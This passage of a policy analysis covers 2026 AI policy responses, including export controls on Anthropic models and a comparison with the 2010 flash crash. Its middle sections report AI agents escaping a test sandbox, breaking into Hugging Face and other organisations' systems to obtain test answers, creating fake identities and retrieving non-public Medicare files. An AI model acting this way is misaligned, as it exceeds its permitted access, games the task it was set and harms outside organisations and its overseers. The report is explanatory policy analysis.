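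The denial is accurate about the written rules. An AI developer that skips the review breaks no known rule, unlike a drug company that sells a medicine without FDA approval. But the denial is harder to reconcile with events. OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed its plan at the government's request. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the export controls, Anthropic refused a voluntary measure and then faced a compulsory one. "Licensing" seems a fair description of the system for the biggest developers in June and July. The system's workings since August are less clear because the terms are secret.

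The compulsory part has a doubtful legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because letting someone use a model is different from exporting it. The Commerce Department might have had a stronger legal case if its rules had listed the models themselves as controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have created such a category, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, so the courts did not settle the question.

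### The argument about China

On 3 August five Democratic senators complained to the administration in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the government might have had good reasons to act, and cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's network. But they objected that nobody could predict the government's decisions. A hospital or an allied government that might lose access to an American model without notice would have reason to choose a Chinese one, which is also cheaper. The senators asked what standard the government applied, under what law, and how a company could appeal. They wanted Congress to put the answers into a statute.

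David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also invoked China, but he opposed restricting access. He warned that doing so meant abandoning the strategy of winning the race through innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The senators used fear of China to argue for clearer rules, whereas after DeepSeek's breakthrough it had mostly served as an argument against rules.

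There is little evidence yet that the restrictions drove customers to China. The senators say that one Chinese laboratory's shares roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable and Mythos, but share prices move for many reasons. Axios found that use of Chinese models had surged in June, and linked this to companies trying to cut costs. The June suspension was also short. The senators' argument is stronger as a prediction that customers will switch to Chinese models if such interruptions keep happening.

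### Allies and banks

The June directive treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, other governments talked about technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), published in the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, took up the same concern. In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU was less dependent on Washington's decisions than most, because two days earlier it had gained the power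 to demand access to models.

Financial officials had an unusually large role in the American response. The June order put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share the flaws that AI finds and coordinate repairs. It also listed community banks among the institutions that should get better tools. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University told Bracy's conference audience that finance is a particular worry because a bank can fail very quickly if people stop trusting that their money is safe, as Silicon Valley Bank did within 48 hours in 2023. AI did not cause that failure, but a cyberattack on a bank could start a similar run.

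### The demand for the dangerous model

The officials who feared Mythos also wanted to use it. When the government began to relax the June controls, it started with the less restricted model, restoring access for federal agencies and selected companies while the public still had no access to the safer one. It did so even though the Defense Department was still in dispute with Anthropic.

Most of the specific instructions in the June order are about using AI. Trump told agencies to expand programmes for AI-based defence, help hospitals and local utilities get access to advanced models, and look for grant money for developers of tools that find flaws. In the opening section, he credits American success to the government's refusal to regulate heavily, and promises "global AI dominance". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order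 frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Anthropic encouraged this view in its April announcement, arguing that the danger was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. There is a real case for using such models defensively, because the flaws exist whether or not a friendly company finds them. But the same reasoning means that an alarming model creates demand for the next one. In April Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Two months later it was selling the public a filtered version of a newer model, and in October it opened its advanced cyber tools to more security professionals through three levels of access.

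The shock's contribution to this is hard to measure, because Anthropic had intended from the start to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards, and AI spending was already rising. The June order is better evidence of acceleration, because it followed directly from the alarm over Mythos and directed agencies to adopt the technology faster.

### How durable is the arrangement?

The American response had two parts, which do very differently on the four signs that an institution will last.

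| Sign | Voluntary framework | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Binding legal basis | An executive order that any president can revoke | An act of Congress, which may not cover this use |
| Staff and budget | Existing agencies, with no money of its own | The Commerce Department's existing officials |
| Power to compel | None on paper | Strong enough to remove two models within hours |
| Supporters | Security agencies, and large developers that reviewed a draft | Security officials |

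The export-control system will almost certainly outlast this administration, but its permanent task is to keep technology away from foreigners. An official's single use of it against a jailbreak does not make it an AI safety institution. The framework is closer to one, but Trump could cancel it as easily as he cancelled Biden's order. The Gold Eagle programme relied on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them, as Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out in a court filing.

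The framework's industry supporters are also lukewarm. Large developers benefit from knowing rules that their smaller competitors cannot see, but OpenAI called the June process a short-term step, and Anthropic wants Congress to replace it with a law. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

### What a security framing builds

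Treating AI as a security problem persuaded an administration hostile to regulation to examine models before release. The pressure also led Anthropic to improve its filter and begin working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government's tests could matter even more. A future law on dangerous models would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the June order started work on one.

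But the same framing narrowed the order, which defines a covered model only by its cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The framing also made the work less public. The main decisions went to the NSA. Around the time Anthropic released Fable, the White House told the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model reviews, according to Gizmodo.

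Inspections can be useful even when they are secret. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants confidentially and still seems to have made them safer. But every company it inspects knows what its inspectors expect, and a separate regulator publishes binding rules. AI developers outside the August meeting did not know what the government expected and had no published binding rules to follow. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government's tests are any good.

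Framing AI as a security problem has so far mainly given the government control over who uses the most capable American models, and that control loses value as other developers catch up. Axios reported in June that two evaluations had found Chinese models already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, but Epoch AI estimated in October that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. On either estimate, keeping a model like Mythos from the wrong users gives defenders a few months at most to repair their software.

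## The OpenAI-Hugging Face breach and the other runaway agents of 2026

Claude Mythos frightened officials because people might use it to break into computer systems. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and they got out of the test environment and took answers to the test from Hugging Face. More cases soon came to light of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, entering real systems during testing or training. Politicians, companies and regulators all reacted, but by December most of the new measures were voluntary or unfinished.

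### The July break-in

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the general public on 9 July. The other was a more capable prototype that it never planned to release. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure everything they could do. A technical report that OpenAI published later gives these dates:

- 8 July: The models begin getting around the controls that should keep them off the internet.
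- 11–13 July: They break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- 19 July: OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI works out that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged it on social media the same day (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI later accepted that earlier warning signs could have led it to respond sooner.

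The damage was small, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The models were trying to solve the test, and they also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and a writer for Fortune (2026) called the episode "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

The breach was a near miss, because models that can break into a company to cheat on a test could presumably break into a hospital or a bank. It was easy to attribute once OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Both companies were American, so nobody could treat the breach as an attack by a rival country or a sign of falling behind. Some AI security experts had said policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the breach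 was it.

People knew who was responsible but disagreed about what had gone wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, saw clear evidence that nobody knows how to make such agents fully safe. The security researcher Jake Williams suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to secure its laboratory. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, complained that the safeguards on commercial models had hampered his company's defence. Hobbhahn's view supports limits on the models, Williams's supports security inspections, and Delangue's supports fewer restrictions. Birkland found the same kind of ambiguity after September 11.

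### The incidents that came out later

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, according to the security firm Sophos. It found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered the real systems of other organisations, the first of them in April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Claude had internet access that Anthropic did not know about. Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise, according to a company statement in The Nightly's *Anthropic's Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. Anthropic said this was less serious than the OpenAI breach because Claude had not escaped from anything, but the company had missed the first incident for about three months.

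Agents also took unauthorised actions in tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that one created fake online identities. The institute said that some of the activity was aimed at real people. Since the companies had the same problem, testing powerful agents seems risky whoever does it.

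The Australian case happened before the July breach but became public two months after it. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of old runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that the responsible agency kept for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

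OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still criticised the company's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). For Australia this was a shock from abroad, although from an ally, and it did not lead to a race. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it is expected to introduce in 2027.

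Judging by these cases, AI incidents look harder to attribute than the July breach alone would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI traced the earlier intrusions by searching their own records, and OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell Australia. If a company does not look, or finds something and keeps quiet, the victim may never learn what happened. Rules about keeping records and reporting incidents may therefore matter as much as rules about controlling models.

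### Bills in Congress

The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on 23 July and cited the breach as an example of the danger. A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out at the same time. It also originated earlier, in a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

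| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models and to report serious incidents | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and transparency reports, and limit state rules on the same subjects | Not passed; one sponsor has outlined changes |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate in September |
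| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw AI far more capable than people | Not passed |

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance the Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported the failure on 17 September. The dispute was within Kennedy's own party, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). About two weeks later, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of Warner's other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). A single senator can block a unanimous consent request, so the failures reveal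 little about how many others would have supported the AI bills.

They do suggest that party leaders were not in a hurry. In mid-September, members of Congress from both parties told the Associated Press that they expected nothing to happen soon. Warner told the agency, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). He said this eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, so he evidently did not think the breach had been enough. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone.

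The elections may have reopened it. Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, and on 18 November they chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post there. He wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, and a Democratic House would still need the Senate and, normally, the president to make it law.

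Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace some state ones, but only as a minimum that states may exceed. In November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not yet published new legal text, and the change could reduce support for the bill if companies and Republicans mainly want relief from state rules.

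### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

The Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity, could order a company to slow down or shut down a model. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime. A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency order could cost ten times as much.

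The bill might not have applied to the event its sponsors cited. The text in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets several conditions, and the July breach met some of them more clearly than others:

| Condition | The July breach |
|---|---|
| The computing used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million | Probably met |
| The company offers the model to others | Met for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the prototype |
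| The company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | Unclear, because neither model was on sale in 2025 |
| The event was a "covered incident" | Possibly, as a loss of control |
| It happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Probably not met |

The testing condition is the biggest obstacle. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, so, as Tom's Hardware observed, an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power.

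The government could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI had lost control of the environment. Hugging Face had also never agreed to take part in a test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the test continued for as long as the models were trying to solve it. A court might accept either reading.

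It is also unclear whether the breach meets the bill's definition of a covered incident. The definition includes events that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage, and the breach came nowhere near either threshold. It also includes a model's interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, and loss of control, which the bill describes as a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI's models were pursuing the goal they had been given, but by means that nobody intended. One of the bill's examples, a model changing safety restrictions without permission, is closer to what happened.

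Excluding tests makes sense because developers run them partly to see whether a model will deceive people or resist a shutdown, and a company that had to report every such result to the government might test less. Congress could keep the exclusion and add that a test ends when a model reaches systems whose owners have not agreed to take part.

The revenue condition would be easier to fix than the testing exclusion. Read literally, it would exempt a company's new model until the year after its release. The sponsors presumably meant the condition to apply to a company's AI products as a group, and the bill requires the department to make yearly updates to its definitions of covered companies and models. The bill has no similar requirement for the definition of an incident, so Congress itself would probably have to fix the testing exclusion.

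Even if the law had been in force and had applied, it might have changed little in July. OpenAI told the public two days after it noticed the activity, well within the 15-day limit. A shutdown switch could not have helped, because the break-in was over by the time OpenAI recognised that something was wrong. The deadline would have mattered more in the Australian case, because OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording that incident. But that agent was also in an internal run, and the bill requires a report to the American government, not to the victim.

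Like the efficacy rule in the 1962 drug law, the power to shut down a commercial model could be useful even if it would not have prevented the event that led to it. Still, Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing rules don't cover what companies do with models internally. The Kill Switch Act would leave much of that activity uncovered.

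### What the states already had

California's law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, had been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report serious risks. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and a state office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

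California's law covers internal use more fully than the Kill Switch Act does. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. But its definition of an incident might also have missed the July breach. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was designed to make models escape.

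The breach may have helped California pass two laws in September on independent checks of AI, but legislators there normally have to introduce bills by February, so the proposals probably came before it. Litigation followed the incidents more directly. Iowa's October lawsuit includes a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If a court accepts that claim, developers could face liability for careless testing without any new law. Congress could change much of this, as the FRONTIER Act's original limits on state rules show.

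### Pauses, assessors and limits

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its work. Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and reorganised some of its safety work, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). These steps dealt with specific faults and did not commit either company to stopping if something similar happened again.

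On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an appeal known as "Pacing the Frontier" that the whole industry had to slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. The oil companies that considered copying the nuclear industry's inspectors had also raised concerns about antitrust law. AI companies cannot easily slow down together without the government's help, and a company that slows down alone may lose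 customers.

Letting in outside evaluators was easier because each company could do it separately. After the breach, OpenAI brought in the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its employees and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

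These assessors can tell the public more than the nuclear industry's inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can. But unlike INPO, they have no insurer or regulator backing them. They work by invitation, and no law requires a company to act on their findings or invite them back.

A body more like INPO was already under discussion. Shortly before OpenAI's admission, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for an industry self-regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a similar body, with membership voluntary at first and compulsory once the safety tests proved reliable. Companies might prefer this to a government agency, but it would need legal backing to enforce its rules on reluctant members.

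On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in a text.

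Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on the idea. He also argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Limiting it would encourage companies to improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at practice tasks and can make them more capable without making them better at predicting text. The objection is serious because the danger from OpenAI's models in July came from what they could do over many steps. Without a better measure, nobody could check whether companies were keeping to an agreement.

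### Europe and China

The European Union already had a law it could use, the AI Act. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including whether their agents had hit any organisation in the EU. Euronews covered the case under the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

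The AI Act exempts research, which leaves a gap like the one in the Kill Switch Act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the law reaches that far. Both views have some merit, because the exemption protects work on systems that are not yet on the market, but Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. If the Commission opens investigations and fails to establish that the Act covers such incidents, developers will have less reason to worry about the Act until they release a model.

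The United States and China also began to talk about AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after a September summit, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

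A channel for incidents is an easy first step, like the hotline of 1963. A runaway agent also endangers both countries in a way that one side's better chatbot does not. But the two governments also had to discuss their quarrels over chips and the copying of models, so it is hard to tell how much the breach contributed. The hotline had engineers, equipment and a signed agreement within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. By early December 2026, the leaders' talks on AI had not produced a comparable public agreement.

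### The case for more capable models

The breach also gave people arguments for faster development. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Hugging Face could also run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without sending sensitive data to another company. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that American policy should support downloadable models good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

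Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments were more likely to restrict such models. He told Kahn and Forlini that if they did, they would also have to take on more of the work of defending organisations. His prediction combines safety rules with a larger public programme of AI development, and the June order after Mythos had already taken steps towards both. The incident, though caused by powerful models, also became a reason for more people to use them. OpenAI encouraged defenders to apply for access to its most capable hacking models and gave access to Hugging Face.

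### Five months later

Further disclosures kept the hacks in the news into December. Lieu had said on television in August that continuing hacks made it urgent to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and the change in the House gave him more influence over what came to a vote. But Congress had missed one opportunity to act before the elections. Members now had a few weeks to agree on the bill's details, and the bill might not cover the breach they were discussing.

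The outside assessments are the most promising start on a new safety institution among the measures that followed the breach. The assessors have staff, access and regular work, but they depend on contracts, and no regulator could close OpenAI or Anthropic for refusing their advice. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market within hours, but it does not appear to have used that power against OpenAI in July. AI developers therefore feared closure less than nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, when that fear helped unite the nuclear industry.

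The calls for restraint have not visibly slowed development. On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI found that the model set a record on an index combining many tests of ability and exceeded the earlier trend. Anthropic may have begun training it well before September, so the release does not prove that Amodei was insincere. The companies would show their intentions more clearly by accepting or refusing a limit that delays a model they are ready to sell.

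## The 2010 flash crash and the outages and cyberattacks of late 2026

OpenAI could trace the July break-in to its own models because no other company was running them. Other shocks have no such obvious source. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and experts still disagree about why. In November 2026, a string of computer failures hit American offices, airlines and banks. Many people suspected AI, but officials found no common cause. Cyberattacks by people using AI also rose sharply that autumn, with many attackers using many different tools. Shocks can lead to lasting safety rules even without a clear culprit. American regulators approved new trading rules five weeks after the 2010 crash.

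### How the crash unfolded

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so selling the contracts protected the company against a fall in the shares it owned. The company used a computer program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When trading got busier, the program sold faster, even if falling prices were the reason.

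The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts like the E-mini, investigated the crash. Their staffs published an account at the end of September 2010, and *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of it. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first to buy the contracts. They soon tried to sell them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Trading was heavy, but hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. By 2:45:28 the waiting orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

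At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Some shares and funds fell much further. Many small investors had standing instructions to sell if a price dropped to a certain level, and the falling market triggered these just as professional traders were withdrawing. Some of the remaining offers were "stub quotes", placeholders at prices such as one cent that nobody expected to use, but computers matched orders with them anyway. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

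The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that the Dow Jones share index had lost 573 points in five minutes. At its lowest it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger the existing market-wide trading halt. The exchanges later cancelled trades that were at least 60% off, but let sales at half price stand.

### The argument over the cause

The official report treated the mutual fund company's sale as the trigger. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, said its markets had "functioned properly". The company's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and it sold more than half of them while the price was recovering. CME had a commercial interest in defending its markets, but the figures make it harder to blame one seller.

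Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the selling program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, so it could not have pushed the price down in the way officials described. But the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms traded in the same pattern during the crash as in the three days before it. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings suggest that a large enough sale could have caused a crash on other days too. But the study does not independently support the official account, because the official report drew on an early version of it and all four researchers had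 worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors brought 22 charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders about where the price is heading. Shortly before the crash he had about $200 million of such orders in the E-mini market, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC said he was significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

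Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, which established that he had manipulated prices but not that he had caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers, Dechert (2020). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. Prosecutors dated his manipulation back to 2009, so he had presumably used the same methods on many days when the market did not crash.

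### Rules that came before the explanation

Twelve days after the crash, the regulators' staffs had six working hypotheses. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported that they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not completely rule these out. The staffs already expected the exchanges to propose pausing trading in individual shares as a remedy.

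The SEC (2010) approved the pauses on 10 June. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. City A.M.'s *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* still described the crash as "unexplained". On 10 September, three weeks before the final report, the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to about a thousand companies and some funds, and clarified which mistaken trades the exchanges would cancel. When the report came out, the heads of the SEC and CFTC could treat it as confirming what they had done (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

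A pause gives buyers time to return and lets people check whether their orders make sense. That helps whether prices are falling because of a fund's clumsy selling, a spoofer or a typing mistake. Prices had recovered after the five-second stop in Chicago, although they might have recovered anyway. The regulators still needed to know something about the crash to design the pauses well. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares on its own, and some people thought this had made the crash worse by sending orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Under the new rule, all the exchanges stopped together.

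The SEC also had the authority it needed because it already regulated the exchanges. There were few enough exchanges for Schapiro to call their leaders to a meeting, and they drafted the rules themselves because they wanted investors to trust the market again. Birkland's untested idea that a clear cause can hinder policy change fits this case quite well, since nobody had yet taken the blame for the crash and a trading pause did not require anyone to.

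Slower and more ambitious rules followed:

| Rule | Timing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | Approved in 2012, permanent since 2019 | Block trades too far from a share's recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the limit |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Ordered in 2012, finished years late | Records orders across the markets so that regulators can see who did what |
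| Regulation SCI | Adopted in 2014 | Makes exchanges and other important trading systems test their technology, keep backups and report failures to the SEC |

The audit trail was the only one of these meant to help find the cause of a crash, and it took the longest. The exchanges had still not built it when police arrested Sarao.

The price bands and the duties for exchanges have outlasted several changes of president, and the SEC has the staff and legal power to enforce them. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, and the new halts stopped trading four times in March 2020. The rules have not always worked well. On 24 August 2015 they triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. The pauses may have contributed, because traders could not easily price a fund while some of the shares it held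 were not trading. The rules also made the market better able to withstand high-frequency trading but left the practice itself largely alone.

### The outages of November 2026

The computer failures of November 2026 affected far more people directly than the flash crash had. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the explanations that the organisations and officials gave:

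| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and its AI assistant | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Its communications network | A malfunction |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug |
| Apple | The App Store, music and customer support | An internal update |
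| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance, including security patches |

The FAA's failure on 13 November grounded planes across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott had problems a few days later. In one week, people in the United States sent 6.4 million failure reports to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Downdetector's head of research thought the cluster was "a bit of a coincidence" and saw a downward trend in outages.

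Many people suspected something worse. A Fortune headline said the White House was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. The administration had found no sign of an attack, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage.

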